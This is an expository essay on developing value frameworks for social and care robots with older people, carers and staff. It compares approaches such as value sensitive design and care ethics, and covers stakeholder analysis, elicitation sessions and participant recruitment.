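# Developing and revising value frameworks for social and care robots with the people who will use them

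## Care robots, values and the cycle of proposing, testing and revising

A social robot interacts with people through speech, gesture or expression. A care robot is one that people use to give or receive care, at home or in an institution such as a nursing home. Many robots are both, because much of what current care robots do is talk. A value framework for such a robot is a list of values, such as autonomy, safety and privacy, with a definition of each and often an order of priority. Designers and care organisations use it to decide how the robot should behave and where it should be used. Researchers can draft the list from ethical theory and earlier studies. It is harder to decide afterwards which responses from older people, relatives and care staff should change it.

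### What the robots do, and whom they affect

Care robots in ordinary use do less than the name suggests. Maria Jose Galvez Trigo and Paul Willis of Cardiff University, writing in Robohub's *Could robots help tackle loneliness?* (2026), point out that current companion machines cannot help people up after a fall, wash them or dress them. Technology is best at prompting and at monitoring, such as detecting a fall and alerting somebody. Robots in laboratories can do more. The Korea Daily's *Care Robots* (2026) reports that at a South Korean forum in October 2026, a Cornell researcher presented a feeding robot that had spent a month in a home, and a Waseda researcher showed humanoids that change a person's posture and help with dressing.

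The care robots already in homes vary widely. ElliQ, a tabletop robot from Intuition Robotics, starts conversations unprompted, gives reminders about medicines and appointments, and suggests things to do. It is in thousands of American homes, according to Grover and Burt's *The Future of Aging at Home Starts Here* (2026). Hyodol is a soft doll with the character of a grandchild, and its maker says about 14,500 are in use in South Korea. According to Geo News' *In ageing South Korea, AI dolls care for the elderly* (2026), it greets its owner when she comes home and reminds her to eat and take her medicine. If she has agreed beforehand, her welfare worker also receives recordings about her sleep, mood, meals and pain. Stretch 4 resembles a coat rack. In the New Hampshire home described in ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026), it rolls into the living room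 several times a day, plays an exercise video for a man with dementia and prompts him to eat lunch or drink water.

Each of these affects more people than its owner. A Hyodol doll changes the daily life of the woman who keeps it, but it also matters to the welfare worker who receives her pain records, the daughter who may worry less or visit less, the official who pays for it and the company that writes its lines. In Value Sensitive Design (VSD), an approach to building technology that takes human values into account, the people who use a system are called direct stakeholders, and those who are affected by it but rarely or never use it are called indirect stakeholders (Friedman, Hendry and Borning, 2017, *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods*).

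Zhong and Schmiedel (2025), in *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, applied the distinction to a robot intended to find nursing-home residents, remind them of therapy appointments and walk them to the therapy room. They classed residents, carers and therapists as direct stakeholders, and relatives and other staff as indirect. The relatives also had a stake of their own, and none of the three who took part liked the idea of the robot having information about the resident's family, which would include them.

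Carers can be direct or indirect stakeholders. A formal carer, who is paid and trained, is a direct stakeholder if she sends the robot to fetch a resident. An informal carer, a relative or friend who gives care unpaid, is direct if she sets the robot's reminders herself and indirect if she only hears about them on the phone. A manager who signs the contract but never uses the robot is also indirect.

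Makers bring their own values to a design, and Friedman and colleagues ask designers to be open about them. Kim Ji-hee, who runs the company behind the Hyodol doll, told AFP that many older Koreans feel empty once nobody needs them. The doll therefore plays a character who depends on its user, saying that it has waited all day and asking to come along next time. In their Robohub piece, Galvez Trigo and Willis favour using companion machines to get people out to meet their friends. A designer who cared more about that would presumably have written a different greeting.

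### Values and value tensions

Friedman and colleagues define a value as "what is important to people in their lives" and add a focus on ethics and morality. Zhong and Schmiedel adopt a broader VSD wording, "what a person or group of people consider important in life". The broader wording is more useful for care robots because it includes values such as efficiency. A nurse who wants the robot to read appointments straight from the calendar cares about efficiency, which is hardly a moral ideal but matters to her working life.

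Autonomy, independence and enablement recur in value frameworks and can sound alike. Autonomy means being able to set one's own goals and choose how to pursue them. Independence means being able to act on one's choices without much help or permission from others. Enablement means having what one needs to realise one's goals, which includes regaining lost abilities. All three are in the six-value framework that Sorell and Draper proposed for robots in older people's homes, with autonomy at the top.

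A value tension arises when serving one value, or one person's value, means serving another less. In a hypothetical case, Edith, who is 84 and has broken her hip, wants to walk to the shop by herself again. She asks for a robot that will remind her to practise in the corridor every afternoon, but one afternoon she would rather sit. If the robot leaves when she first refuses, it respects her choice that day but does less for her enablement. If it keeps asking, she may walk more but feel nagged. If it reports the refusal, a physiotherapist can check on her, but she loses some privacy. A rule like "do what the user wants" doesn't resolve the tension, because Edith wants both to sit now and to walk to the shop again.

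Zhong and Schmiedel met much the same problem in their nursing home: what the robot should do when a resident refuses therapy. Every group except the residents wanted it to try some persuasion first. All of them agreed that the resident's final refusal should stand, though care staff and therapists also wanted the robot to notify them. That agreement leaves open questions such as how many attempts are too many. One therapist, who normally tries at least twice, wondered whether a robot could recognise when another attempt was worth making.

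### The three investigations of Value Sensitive Design

Researchers have been developing value sensitive design (VSD) since the mid-1990s. It combines three kinds of investigation, which Friedman and colleagues call conceptual, empirical and technical. Van Wynsberghe's care-centred version (CCVSD) adapts VSD to care robots.

A conceptual investigation is mostly desk work. Researchers consider, often with help from philosophy, who the stakeholders are, what "privacy" ought to mean in a bathroom, and whether safety can ever outrank autonomy. In an empirical investigation, they study the people and the setting using any social science method, such as interviews, surveys or observation. In a technical investigation, they either examine how an existing device helps or hinders a value, or design a new one to support it.

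The investigations inform one another, as in a study by Kim and colleagues, described by Zhong and Schmiedel, of a robot that uses images to detect falls in the bathroom. In the conceptual part, the researchers chose to examine dignity, control, autonomy and privacy. In the empirical part, they asked medical staff and carers about the dilemma of an older person who needs monitoring but also wants privacy. The medical staff worried about dignity and wanted the filming to stop when the person asked. The carers thought their duty of care required observation, even if it somewhat compromised dignity and autonomy. The technical result was software that analyses the movement of a person's joints and does not store the camera data.

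That software then raises a new conceptual question, whether a robot that registers someone's posture but keeps no pictures still intrudes on her. Older people would be the obvious ones to ask, especially since only staff and carers had been given the dilemma. When Friedman and colleagues call the method iterative, they mean this going back and forth. *About VSD*, the introduction on the approach's website, sums up the attitude as a commitment to progress rather than perfection.

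### The cycle in six steps

The steps below follow one convenient order for a care-robot project. VSD requires neither these steps nor a fixed schedule for its three investigations.

1. Propose a list of values, with definitions and, if the designers are prepared to defend one, an order of priority.
2. Test the list with the people the robot will affect. The general name for this is elicitation, which covers any method of getting people to express what they value, such as interviews, cards or scenarios.
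3. Analyse what they said. Researchers label passages in the transcripts, either with categories they fixed beforehand (directed coding) or with categories they draw from the text itself (open coding).
4. Revise or operationalise. A revision changes the framework: its values, their definitions, their order or its scope. Operationalisation leaves the framework alone and turns a value into rules, procedures or technical requirements.
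5. Design the robot, along with the routines and staff duties around it.
6. Check the result in use, over weeks or months, and go back to whichever earlier step the trouble comes from.

Step 4 requires much of the judgement. If residents like Edith say that the robot should ask twice at most, that is a rule for applying autonomy, and the framework can stay as it is. If they say instead that a walk is only worth taking when somebody comes along, a framework that lists autonomy, safety and enablement but not company has a gap that adjusting the reminders won't fill.

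Step 6 can reveal things that interviews easily miss. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026) summarises work that Manavi and colleagues published in 2025 on Pepper, a humanoid social robot, in a UK care home. Over three months, staff used it for about an hour a day, mostly with one resident at a time. The sessions went better when staff could easily tailor the robot's activities and routines, while poor reliability and lack of time limited its use. In follow-up work, the researchers gave care professionals a simple mobile app for setting up the robot's content and behaviour. The professionals then used the robot more and relied less on technical staff. The remedy here was a design change (step 5), although the finding could also suggest that staff control over the robot belongs among the values.

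### Why designers should ask, and how far to believe the answers

Consulting users takes time, but a well-argued list of values may not be an adequate substitute, partly because designers miss values. Zhong and Schmiedel took 14 values from earlier literature, printed them on cards and asked interviewees to choose the three that mattered most for each of the robot's tasks. After interviews and focus groups with 23 participants in total, they had 22 values, eight of them new. One of the new values, individuality (meeting each resident's own needs and preferences), was the second most frequently mentioned overall.

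The count of eight slightly overstates the method's success. Humour and mindfulness each came from a single participant, and "care" was an easy addition to a list that draws on care ethics but omits it. Collaboration and efficiency are better evidence for the method, because they matter to the carers and therapists who would work with the robot as a sort of colleague, and a list written with only the resident in mind could easily leave them out.

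Surveys in South Korea, reported by The Korea Daily, show how much older people and care workers can differ in what they want from a robot. Among 104 people aged 65 and over living in the community, the most wanted function was a safety check during bathing and toilet use (32.7%). Among 115 nursing-home workers, it was walking support to prevent falls (39.1%), and the broader category they ranked highest was moving people, for instance from bed to wheelchair. Yet 31.7% of the older respondents worried about a robot touching their bodies, and 29.8% worried that fewer people would come to see them. The two samples come from different settings, so part of the gap may reflect where people live. Still, a maker who consulted only the workers could have built a lifting robot without learning that some older people worry about being touched by a robot.

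Another problem is that people can mean different things by the same value word. Residents in the Zhong and Schmiedel study connected respect with their right to decide for themselves. Two relatives thought the robot should politely show some authority, because residents might otherwise not follow it. Everybody could have accepted a framework that listed "respect", and the designers would have discovered the disagreement only when they had to program a response to a resident who stops halfway down the corridor. Trust was also ambiguous. The card defined it as reliability, but for one resident it also meant that anything they told the robot would stay confidential.

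Participation also matters morally, because people who must live or work with a robot have a claim to a say in it, even if they only confirm what the designers already thought. That claim seems especially strong when deciding what should happen to a companion robot, and to the secrets and personal data in it, once its owner dies. Clara Xie, a doctoral student at the University of Calgary, is asking older people this question in a participatory study because, she says, researchers do not know the answers (Sweatman, 2026, *Robot study gives seniors say in era of AI*).

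In practice, users often have little say. *Listening before Asking* (2026) notes that in dementia-care research, older adults and carers usually serve as informants, testers or co-designers and rarely help to shape the interview questions or the analysis. *An Edge-Host-Cloud Architecture for Robot-Agnostic, Caregiver-in-the-Loop Personalized Cognitive Exercise* (2026) draws on a robot deployment at several dementia-care sites and argues for treating carers as ongoing collaborators. Carers at those sites had pointed out ways of adapting the robot to individual people that it could not manage by itself.

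The first doubt about developing value frameworks with future users is that most participants have never lived with a care robot, so they are partly guessing. Momotaz Begum, whose University of New Hampshire laboratory runs the Stretch pilot, told ABC News that her group had asked older adults at memory care units what sort of robot they would like at home. Many preferred something like a pet, and a common remark was that Stretch looked like a coat hanger. Over time, she said, the laboratory learned that looks did not matter. This is the kind of error one would expect from people without experience of the robot, but the account is one researcher's recollection, and people may well guess less accurately about appearance than about privacy or being hurried.

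Such shifts are hard to measure. *Towards Considerate Human-Robot Coexistence* (2026) asked participants in a long co-design process to rate, from 1 to 5, how promising healthcare robots had seemed to them before the process and after it. They gave the "before" rating from memory, so the comparison shows how they think their views changed, which may differ from how their views actually changed. Living with a robot is a more direct test. In the Texas study that Grover and Burt describe, people aged 65 and over will keep ElliQ at home for about eight weeks. The lead researcher, Melissa Morrow, says that a robot's failure to fit into someone's life will also count as a finding.

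Some of what people say in an interview is based on experience rather than guesswork. Zhong and Schmiedel asked about each task twice, first as staff handle it now and then as a robot might, and they showed a few residents a real robot in action. The resident who said that the robot must not enter his room without permission was drawing on years of other people entering it. He could not know whether he would still want the robot's reminders in the third month. A framework can include answers based on experience straight away, but forecasts about life with a robot are better treated as provisional until people have lived with one.

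## Drawing up the first list of values

Most teams have settled on some values before they speak to any users. Someone who builds a robot to prompt exercise has decided that exercise is worth repeated reminders, and someone who writes an interview question about cameras has decided that privacy matters. A written list at least lets participants see these assumptions and object to them. Designers have based such lists on the robot's purpose, what carers do, public guidelines and earlier publications. Some researchers prefer to meet participants without a list.

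### From the robot's purpose

Tom Sorell and Heather Draper began with the robot's job. Their *Robot carers, ethics, and older people* (2014) concerns companion robots for frail people who live at home, often alone, and who have the mental capacity to make their own decisions. Such a robot is supposed to make up for reduced physical abilities and to relieve isolation. Sorell and Draper listed six values for it. Three of them are autonomy, independence and enablement, which concern setting one's own goals, acting on them without other people's help or permission, and having the means to realise them. The others are:

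- Safety: being able to avoid pain and harm without much difficulty.
- Privacy: being able to pursue one's goals unobserved.
- Social connectedness: regular contact with friends and family, and a safe way to meet strangers if one wants to.

They put autonomy first because adults keep the right to run their own lives in old age. On this view, a competent 85-year-old may skip her physiotherapy, however unwise that is, just as a competent 45-year-old may, and putting a robot in her house does not give her relatives the authority to stop her.

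Ranking autonomy first fits the definitions closely. The definitions of independence, enablement and privacy all refer to the person's own goals, so it is hard to see how a robot could promote these values while overriding those goals. This makes the framework coherent, but anyone who doubts that autonomy comes first would have to redefine half the list.

The argument for the ranking is also weaker outside the setting it was made for. Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe (2015), in *When Should We Use Care Robots?*, readily accept that older people at home can decide for themselves what good care is, but they think a nursing home, with its many staff, roles and procedures, cannot always comply with each resident's wishes. Autonomy has limits even at home. They borrow the example of a mentally competent person who asks a lifting robot to drop her from a balcony, and point out that a human helper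 who respected her autonomy would also refuse.

Moreover, all six values belong to the older person. Carers can benefit when a robot serves these values, but the list doesn't cover a nurse's wish for the robot to read appointments straight from the calendar. A list drawn from the robot's purpose depends on what its writers think that purpose is, and these writers took it to be helping one person live as she chooses.

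### From the practice of care

Van Wynsberghe's care-centred version of Value Sensitive Design (CCVSD) starts from the care that people already give each other. In *Service robots, care ethics, and design* (2016), she presents it as a response to the criticism that people using VSD have no ethical theory for deciding which values should be included in a design. She uses care ethics, which begins with the relationships, roles and responsibilities between particular people, and only then weighs duties and consequences. She accepts that designers could base VSD on another theory.

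The political theorist Joan Tronto divided care into phases, each with a moral quality that shows how well someone has carried it out. Van Wynsberghe uses these four "moral elements" as her list of values:

- Attentiveness: noticing that someone needs something.
- Responsibility: taking it on oneself to see that the need is met.
- Competence: doing the work well.
- Reciprocity, or responsiveness: the person receiving care responds to it, and the carer adjusts.

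The moral elements are one of five components that a team has to describe, along with the context (a hospital ward, a nursing home, a private home), the practice (lifting, bathing, feeding), the actors, and the type of robot, which may assist a carer, enable someone to do more or replace a carer. The team first visits the place and describes the practice as people actually carry it out, including its faults. It works out who is responsible for what and how the four moral elements appear. Then it describes the robot, repeats the analysis with the robot in place, compares the two analyses and makes recommendations.

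In an undated talk, *Understanding the complexity of care in context*, Van Wynsberghe applied a shorter form of this to lifting a nursing-home resident out of bed. Her starting point already includes a mechanical lift. The nurse works it by remote control and does not touch the resident, who hangs too high for eye contact. She then considered two Japanese machines developed in the 2000s. HAL is an exoskeleton that takes some of the weight while the nurse lifts, and RI-MAN is a robot that lifts a person by itself.

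| Moral element | Mechanical lift | HAL | RI-MAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attentiveness | The nurse watches the remote control, perhaps more than the resident | Nurse and resident | Robot |
| Responsibility | Nurse and lift | Nurse and robot | Robot |
| Competence | The lift manages angle, speed and duration, but not the social side | Nurse and robot | Robot |
| Reciprocity | The nurse can tell whether and when the lifting has happened, which the machine cannot perceive alone | Nurse and resident | Robot |

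Van Wynsberghe concluded that HAL was the ethically sound choice for hospitals and nursing homes. Residents there need to build trust in the staff so that they will later be honest about symptoms and take their medicine. With RI-MAN, they would learn to trust a machine instead. She was more open to using RI-MAN in private homes. The question is relevant again because the humanoids that the Waseda researcher showed in October 2026 can also change a person's posture.

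The table shows why robot designers might want to study a practice before listing values. An engineer who thought of lifting as transport would list safety and efficiency, and would probably choose RI-MAN. But the analysis depends on an observer's description of what lifting is, and a resident who dislikes being handled by strangers might describe it differently.

Van Wynsberghe and Filippo Santoni de Sio took up this difficulty by distinguishing goal-directed activities, which people do for a result outside the activity, from practice-oriented ones, which people do largely for their own sake. Lifting can be either. Some people see it as a way of getting from the bed to the wheelchair and may prefer a machine, while for others, in their physical frailty, it is an important moment of human contact. Both views are legitimate, so the two philosophers would let the older person choose, within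 the limits that a nursing home imposes. They add that the choice is real only if people who refuse the robot can still get a human carer, which economic pressure may make unlikely.

Some activities can be divided between a robot and a person. One example is collecting urine from children who are having chemotherapy, a task that exposes nurses to toxic drugs. In one design, a robot fetches the sample from the bathroom, but it cannot start until a nurse confirms that she is there, and she decides what happens to the sample afterwards. The nurse avoids the toxins and stays responsible for the child's care, whereas a designer who had listed safety as the only value might have sent the robot alone.

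A drawback of CCVSD is that its list of values is closed. Umbrello, Capasso and colleagues (2021), in *Value Sensitive Design to Achieve the UN SDGs with AI*, noticed that van Wynsberghe's diagram of the framework leaves room for additions under the other components but not under the four moral elements. She said in her talk that the values in health organisations' guidelines all fit within those four, which may be true if the terms are read broadly enough. Umbrello, Capasso and colleagues think the framework obscures privacy and efficiency. Zhong and Schmiedel had to add efficiency, among other values, to their own list after talking to people in a nursing home.

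Van Wynsberghe's reciprocity requirement also excludes some people who need care. She counts something as a care practice only if it responds to a need and both parties intentionally take part. A robot milking a cow that walks up to it meets this definition, but looking after an infant or a patient in a coma does not, although she insists that both deserve care. Many robots are meant for people with dementia, some of whom will eventually lose the ability to guide their carers in the way she requires. A team working with them would have to loosen the requirement or find another source of values.

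It is also hard to say how well the method works. According to *From care practices to speculative vignettes*, it has been widely acclaimed, but the researchers knew of no empirical study that had followed it. Engineers have begun to adapt it, as Landuyt (2026) does in *From Moral Will to Moral Skill*.

### Whether care ethics needs principles

*Parity and the Resolution of Value Conflicts in Design* identifies an assumption behind CCVSD: that the four elements, with enough detail about the context, will settle any conflict between values. The lifting case suggests they won't. A mechanical lift may be more competent than a tired nurse but make her less attentive, and the list doesn't determine whether competence or attentiveness matters more. Van Wynsberghe reached her verdict by adding the claim that trust between staff and residents is especially important in a nursing home.

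Pirni, Balistreri and colleagues (2021) raise a broader objection in *Robot Care Ethics Between Autonomy and Vulnerability*. They think a machine can't be expected to practise care ethics without principles. A good carer relies on sympathy and character, which a robot lacks, so its designers need to substitute something for them. Pirni and colleagues still share Tronto's suspicion of general rules. A robot programmed to protect its patient might try to stop a surgeon from operating on him, and adding rules to prevent this tends to create new conflicts.

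They propose two principles, autonomy and vulnerability, and call them "orientative", meaning that they guide a decision without determining it. Autonomy in their sense includes care for the autonomy of others as well as doing what one likes. Everybody is vulnerable, the nurse as much as the resident, since nobody survives or achieves anything alone. Neither principle takes priority over the other, even in an extreme conflict.

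Edith asked for daily reminders to walk and then wanted to sit. Sorell and Draper's ranking gives the robot's designers a reason to let her sit. Pirni and colleagues sensibly advise considering both her decision and her reliance on other people's encouragement, but they don't say whether the robot should ask again. By refusing to rank the principles, they avoid the rigidity they dislike in rules but lose the guidance that made principles attractive.

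The objection is also partly misdirected. Pirni and colleagues treat CCVSD as a way of programming a robot to behave morally, whereas van Wynsberghe says it concerns the ethics of designers, users and policy makers, not the ethics of the robot. A machine's lack of sympathy matters less if people make the judgements and the machine only has to fit into their work. But Pirni and colleagues' worry gets harder to dismiss as robots come to decide more for themselves during a conversation. For a first list, the useful part of their proposal is probably vulnerability, because it covers carers' own needs, which Sorell and Draper's six values leave out.

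### From public goals and guidelines

Care ethics directs attention to a few people in a room. A robot that runs on AI may also involve a manufacturer, a health service and a company that stores the data, and none of them will be at the bedside. The same five researchers who defended the two principles tried in another paper to bring these parties in. They used a scheme that Steven Umbrello and Ibo van de Poel had proposed for AI in general in *Mapping Value Sensitive Design onto AI for Social Good Principles* (2021). It has three tiers:

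1. Values that any AI system should respect. These come from the European Commission's expert group on AI: human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability, which means that people can understand the system and that somebody answers for it. They act as limits on a design.
2. Values that the design should promote as far as possible. These come from the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals.
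3. Values specific to the context, particularly those that the people involved hold.

Umbrello, Capasso and colleagues applied the scheme to PHAROS 2.0, a robot from 2019 that watches older people exercise at home, recognises what they are doing, recommends further exercises and reports to medical staff. Under the first tier, prevention of harm led them to consider the robot's databases, which hold information about the user's health, exercise and carers. Under the second tier, they chose the goal of healthy lives for all ages, specifically its target of universal access to health care, and from this they derived the values of accessibility, accuracy and affordability. The third tier covers whatever the other two leave out, such as emotional attachment to the robot.

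This was a conceptual exercise, but it shows how guidelines can help a team identify concerns that users may not raise. Edith would be unlikely to mention in an interview that her neighbour can't afford the robot, or that her carer's details are in its database. The scheme also separates limits from aims. A team can trade some encouragement for some peace and quiet, but it should not weaken the carer's data protection because Edith likes the robot's recommendations.

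The goals are so broad, however, that they could apply to almost any health device. A designer who knows that PHAROS 2.0 promotes healthy lives still doesn't know how it should speak to someone who has stopped halfway through an exercise. The expert group's four values aren't specific to care either. Most of the values particular to living with a care robot end up in the third tier, which a team has to fill by some other method.

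### From earlier research, checked by experts

Abbo, Belpaeme and Spitale (2025) took their list from the literature in *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions*. In March 2024 they searched four databases for work from 2006 to 2023 on values and social robots in health care, education and private homes. They found 2,079 records and had 734 left after removing duplicates and poor matches. They then screened the abstracts and full texts and kept 43 papers. From these they copied out 235 passages, which they sorted into 24 topics under nine values.

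They then invited 14 European experts in the philosophy and ethics of technology to review the list. Six took part, in two online focus groups of about two hours. Before seeing the list, each expert noted the values at stake in four fictional scenarios. The researchers then showed them the nine values and asked for criticism.

The revised list groups 26 topics under eight values: agency, connectedness, privacy, autonomy, equity, dignity, virtue and welfare. The experts preferred "equity", which allows for different needs, to "equality", which had meant that the robot treats everyone the same. "Honour" became "dignity". "Truth" is no longer a heading, and its two topics, accountability and transparency, moved to equity and privacy. Each topic is marked as positive or negative, so connectedness includes both companionship and the danger that the robot replaces human company.

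The experts also split the original "autonomy" in two, so anyone who borrows this list has to read the definitions. In the new version, autonomy means thinking and deciding free of outside influence, and it covers emotional attachment and manipulation. Physical freedom, including independence from other people's help, comes under agency. A team that merged this list with Sorell and Draper's might not notice that the two define "autonomy" differently.

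A literature review protects against one researcher's oversights, but it can repeat those of the whole field. All the papers came from institutions in North America and Western Europe, and only three of the studies included people such as parents, teachers or carers alongside the robot's users. No topic under welfare is negative. Abbo and colleagues suggest this may be because researchers don't consider social robots capable enough to do much harm. Their search criteria, which excluded physical assistive technology, probably contributed too. A team building a feeding or lifting robot would have to add physical dangers to the list.

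The experts could not correct all of this because they were also European ethicists, and Abbo and colleagues acknowledge that users might see things differently. They also report that their analysis reached saturation, the point at which further discussion yields nothing new. With six participants from neighbouring fields, this may reflect the group's small size and similar backgrounds rather than full coverage of the subject.

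The researchers turned the list into an online tool, the HRI (human-robot interaction) Value Compass, which takes a designer through questions about the context and then about each topic. Of 46 people recruited for a pilot study, 20 finished it, and 16 of those were students, from bachelor to doctoral level. The 20 participants used the tool on two scenarios and took 70 minutes on average. They tended to agree that it had helped them find values they would otherwise have missed (4.05 on a five-point scale), but they were lukewarm about using it in their own future studies (2.90). Nobody analysed the scenarios without the tool for comparison, so the 4.05 rating shows only what users believed about its effect. The drop-out rate and the low interest in future use suggest that a busy team might prefer a shorter list.

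### Starting without a list

In *Values as Lived Experience* (2009), which was not about robots, Christopher Le Dantec, Erika Poole and Susan Wyche argued that a ready-made list of values draws researchers towards the values it names and away from those that people express in their own terms. They also objected to the usual practice of defining values before meeting people. They proposed meeting people first, and gave three case studies of methods for discovering local values.

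A researcher who starts with a list of values can miss what matters to a nursing home resident. Suppose a resident says she dislikes the robot because it comes during the hour when she and her neighbour watch the birds. The researcher might file this under "social connectedness" or "autonomy" and ask nothing more. Neither label is wrong, but both leave out what may matter most to her, which is that this part of the day belongs to the two of them. A researcher without a list would have more reason to ask why that hour matters to her.

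Defenders of VSD reply that its lists are aids to thinking, which researchers can add to, and are not meant to be complete. Alan Borning, one of the approach's founders, accepted much of the criticism. In *Next Steps for Value Sensitive Design* (2012), he and Michael Muller kept lists as heuristics but asked researchers to say whose list it was and what setting it came from, and to give participants more of a voice in published work. They also wanted VSD's claims about universal values to be more moderate.

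Zhong and Schmiedel's participants began with 14 cards and still raised further values, which is some evidence that a list need not stop people from thinking beyond it. But nobody knows what they would have said without the cards, so the result can't rule out the effect that Le Dantec, Poole and Wyche feared.

Working without a list has its own weaknesses. Umbrello, Capasso and colleagues report the criticism that VSD lacks a clear way to tell a moral value from a preference. Relying only on elicitation makes this worse, because it gives a team no grounds for ranking one value above another. It can also overlook people who did not take part. Even without a written list, researchers rely on their own assumptions about what counts as a value when they decide that the birds are about a value and a complaint about the robot's colour is not.

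One compromise is to give people questions instead of value words. Kathrin Bednar and Sarah Spiekermann of the Vienna University of Economics and Business explored this in *Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy* (2022), using questions based on three moral theories. The utilitarian questions are about good and bad consequences for everyone affected, the virtue ethics questions are about effects on people's character, and the duty ethics questions are about the principles a person considers binding. For Edith's robot, a team might ask what would happen if it reminded her every day for a year, what sort of person she or her daughter might become by relying on it, and whether it would break any rule her physiotherapist lives by. Such questions leave the answers open but make it less likely that everyone will talk only about privacy. They are still a kind of list, because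 the theories determine which kinds of issues people consider.

### Choosing a start, and combining two

A list is most useful when sessions have to be short or when participants would find an open question hard. Someone with memory problems may struggle to say what she values in a robot but have a firm opinion on whether it should knock before entering. Lists also help teams include values that matter to people who are not interviewed, such as the privacy of visitors whom the robot's camera records. A list is almost essential for values that the law protects.

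The case for starting without a list is stronger where there is little relevant literature. A team in rural Korea that started from the HRI Value Compass would inherit mostly Western concerns, and might learn more from a week in the village. The case is also stronger when participants know a practice thoroughly. Nurses who have lifted people for twenty years can describe what can go wrong without using value cards as prompts.

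Most projects can draw on both the team's own list and the participants' accounts, if they do so in the right order. The team writes its list first, so that its members know what they are assuming, but doesn't show it to participants yet. Participants describe an ordinary day and say what they would hate to lose. They then see the list and say what is missing, what they don't understand and what they would cross out. If they saw the list first, nobody could tell afterwards whether a value such as privacy came from them or from the list. Abbo and colleagues used much the same order with their experts, and it would suit residents and carers as well.

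The team should also record where each value came from, because they may not remember six months later, and a value that a designer added on a hunch is easier to drop than one that protects someone who was absent. The team can put off ranking the values unless someone has an argument for a particular order, as Sorell and Draper did. Even then, the team should note which people and places the argument covers.

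The first list for Edith's robot might include autonomy, enablement and safety, which come from the robot's purpose. Watching her physiotherapist at work might add attentiveness and reciprocity, and data protection for both women might be included as a limit. The list should also have blank lines for Edith's own values. She may want to add company, if what she misses about walking to the shop is the person she used to walk with.

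## Choosing participants and the form of the sessions

A team that leaves blank lines on its first list of values for other people to fill in has to decide who those people are and how to ask them. Both decisions affect the answers. Care workers may say things about their manager that they would not say if he were in the session. Someone who has lived with a robot for a month can answer questions that she could only guess at before.

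### Working out who has a stake

A stakeholder analysis lists the people a robot will affect and what each of them could gain or lose. A simple way to do one is to trace the robot's ordinary day on paper and list everyone who uses it, works around it, appears in its recordings, receives its data, pays for it or is responsible when something goes wrong. The team then marks each person as a direct or indirect stakeholder and decides who can speak for each group. If the sessions have too few places for everyone, the people with the most to lose and the least power to refuse the robot have the best claim to a place.

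A robot that carries plates in a care-home dining room affects more people than the residents and servers. A cleaner has to disinfect it, visitors pass in front of its camera, and the owner is legally responsible if it knocks somebody over. In *Responsible and adaptive robots in care home settings*, Boudouraki, Waheed and colleagues (2025) ask researchers to include less obvious participants, including managers, volunteers, cleaners, IT technicians and relatives. The professionals in their workshop pointed out that care homes generally have no IT specialist, so other staff would have to learn to run the robot.

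A robot can both help and burden a user's relatives. In *Mutual Shaping in the Design of Socially Assistive Robots*, Winkle, Caleb-Solly and colleagues (2019) report that therapists thought a robot could spare families the strain of prompting someone to exercise, but one therapist added that parents might feel guilty about handing a child over to a machine.

Staff can misjudge what the people they look after want, so relying on staff to speak for them is risky, even though staff are easier to recruit and used to meetings. Another therapist in that study gave an example from an earlier project on video appointments. The therapists had firmly opposed the idea, but the patients loved it. The therapist concluded that what had felt like concern for patients had really been about "my satisfaction and the rewards for me".

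### Separate tables or one

Boudouraki and colleagues invited four older members of the public (three men and a woman, average age 70) and four professionals, and seated the two groups at separate tables so that neither perspective would dominate. Everyone tried on sensors, from a smartwatch to headsets that record brain activity, and met four robots: the humanoid Pepper, the animal-like MiRo, the wheeled Temi and the four-legged Spot. The two groups then discussed a scenario in which robots helped a human server in a care-home dining room, and suggested better uses for the technology.

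The researchers sorted the discussion using NASSS, a framework for studying why health-care organisations adopt a technology, abandon it or fail to spread it. Its seven domains are the condition the technology is meant for, the technology itself, its value to those involved, the adopters, the organisation, the wider context, and whether use of the technology lasts.

Both tables wanted robots to support human carers rather than replace them, but the professionals were stricter. They saw mealtimes as a chance to build rapport and check on residents, and they wanted robots to work "backstage", for instance carrying bedsheets. They also saw a use for fall sensors. The older people were more relaxed, and some liked the idea of a robot pet, but they noted that a person who clears away a plate will also ask whether you want more.

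Neither group trusted the sensor data. When the researchers suggested that readings of staff stress could help share out the work, the professionals rejected the idea outright because they expected managers to use the data to cut costs. The older people would wear sensors only for something serious, and doubted whether it was ethical to put them on residents who could not consent. Only the professionals discussed organisational issues, such as the waste of training staff who soon leave. Neither group said much about the wider context or long-term use.

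The seating plan helped show which worries the groups shared and which only one group had. The professionals' distrust of management also suggests that managers should have their own table. But there were only eight participants, and the older people came from the general public rather than from a care home. The article is also inconsistent about whether the professionals had worked in care homes or conducted research there. This matters because much of what they said defended care workers' skills. NASSS is about adoption, so a team that uses it for work on values will have to ask separately what people would want to protect even if the robot were a success.

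When groups meet separately, they never hear each other's reasons, and the team has to settle their disagreements alone. In a mixed group, a nurse can explain why she wants the robot to report a refused walk, and a resident can tell her how that would feel. But the resident may depend on that nurse for help in the bathroom, and is then unlikely to disagree with her strongly. Winkle and colleagues describe a compromise from a 2017 project with older adults who had depression. The older adults worked on robot designs over several workshops before therapists saw the designs and commented on them.

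When sessions involve couples or families, the person receiving care can choose whether to take part alone or together with them. In *Trust, consistency and transparency*, a study of respite care at home, people with dementia could be interviewed with or without their family carer. A carer can help the person remember and find words, but may also answer for them. It is best to offer the choice when the carer is out of the room.

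### How recruitment skews the sample

Care home staff can find participants quickly because they know all the residents, but they may well first suggest those who are cheerful, talkative and unlikely to cause trouble. For *Exploring robot-led activities between people living with dementia and family care partners*, Limprayoon, Ghose and colleagues (2026) recruited 17 pairs through a dementia-care facility, using class advertisements, door-to-door visits, word of mouth and direct invitations. They excluded residents of the skilled-nursing areas because of the risk. Each person with dementia came with a care partner, who was a spouse or partner in 14 of the pairs, so the study also missed people who had nobody to come with. Three pairs had already helped to design the robot, which may have led them to judge it more favourably.

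Volunteers for technology research are unusual in other ways. *Personal Narratives in Technology Design* (Ostrowski, Harrington and colleagues, 2021) describes 28 older Americans recruited through emails, community groups and social media. Although the researchers took care to include a wide range of incomes, all 28 participants were white, 26 had a college education and 26 owned a smartphone. They excluded anyone without WiFi at home because the robot needed it. Unfamiliarity with technology is unlikely to explain these participants' worries about surveillance, so those worries deserve to be taken seriously. Their enthusiasm for reminders is weaker evidence of what people who have never owned a smartphone would want.

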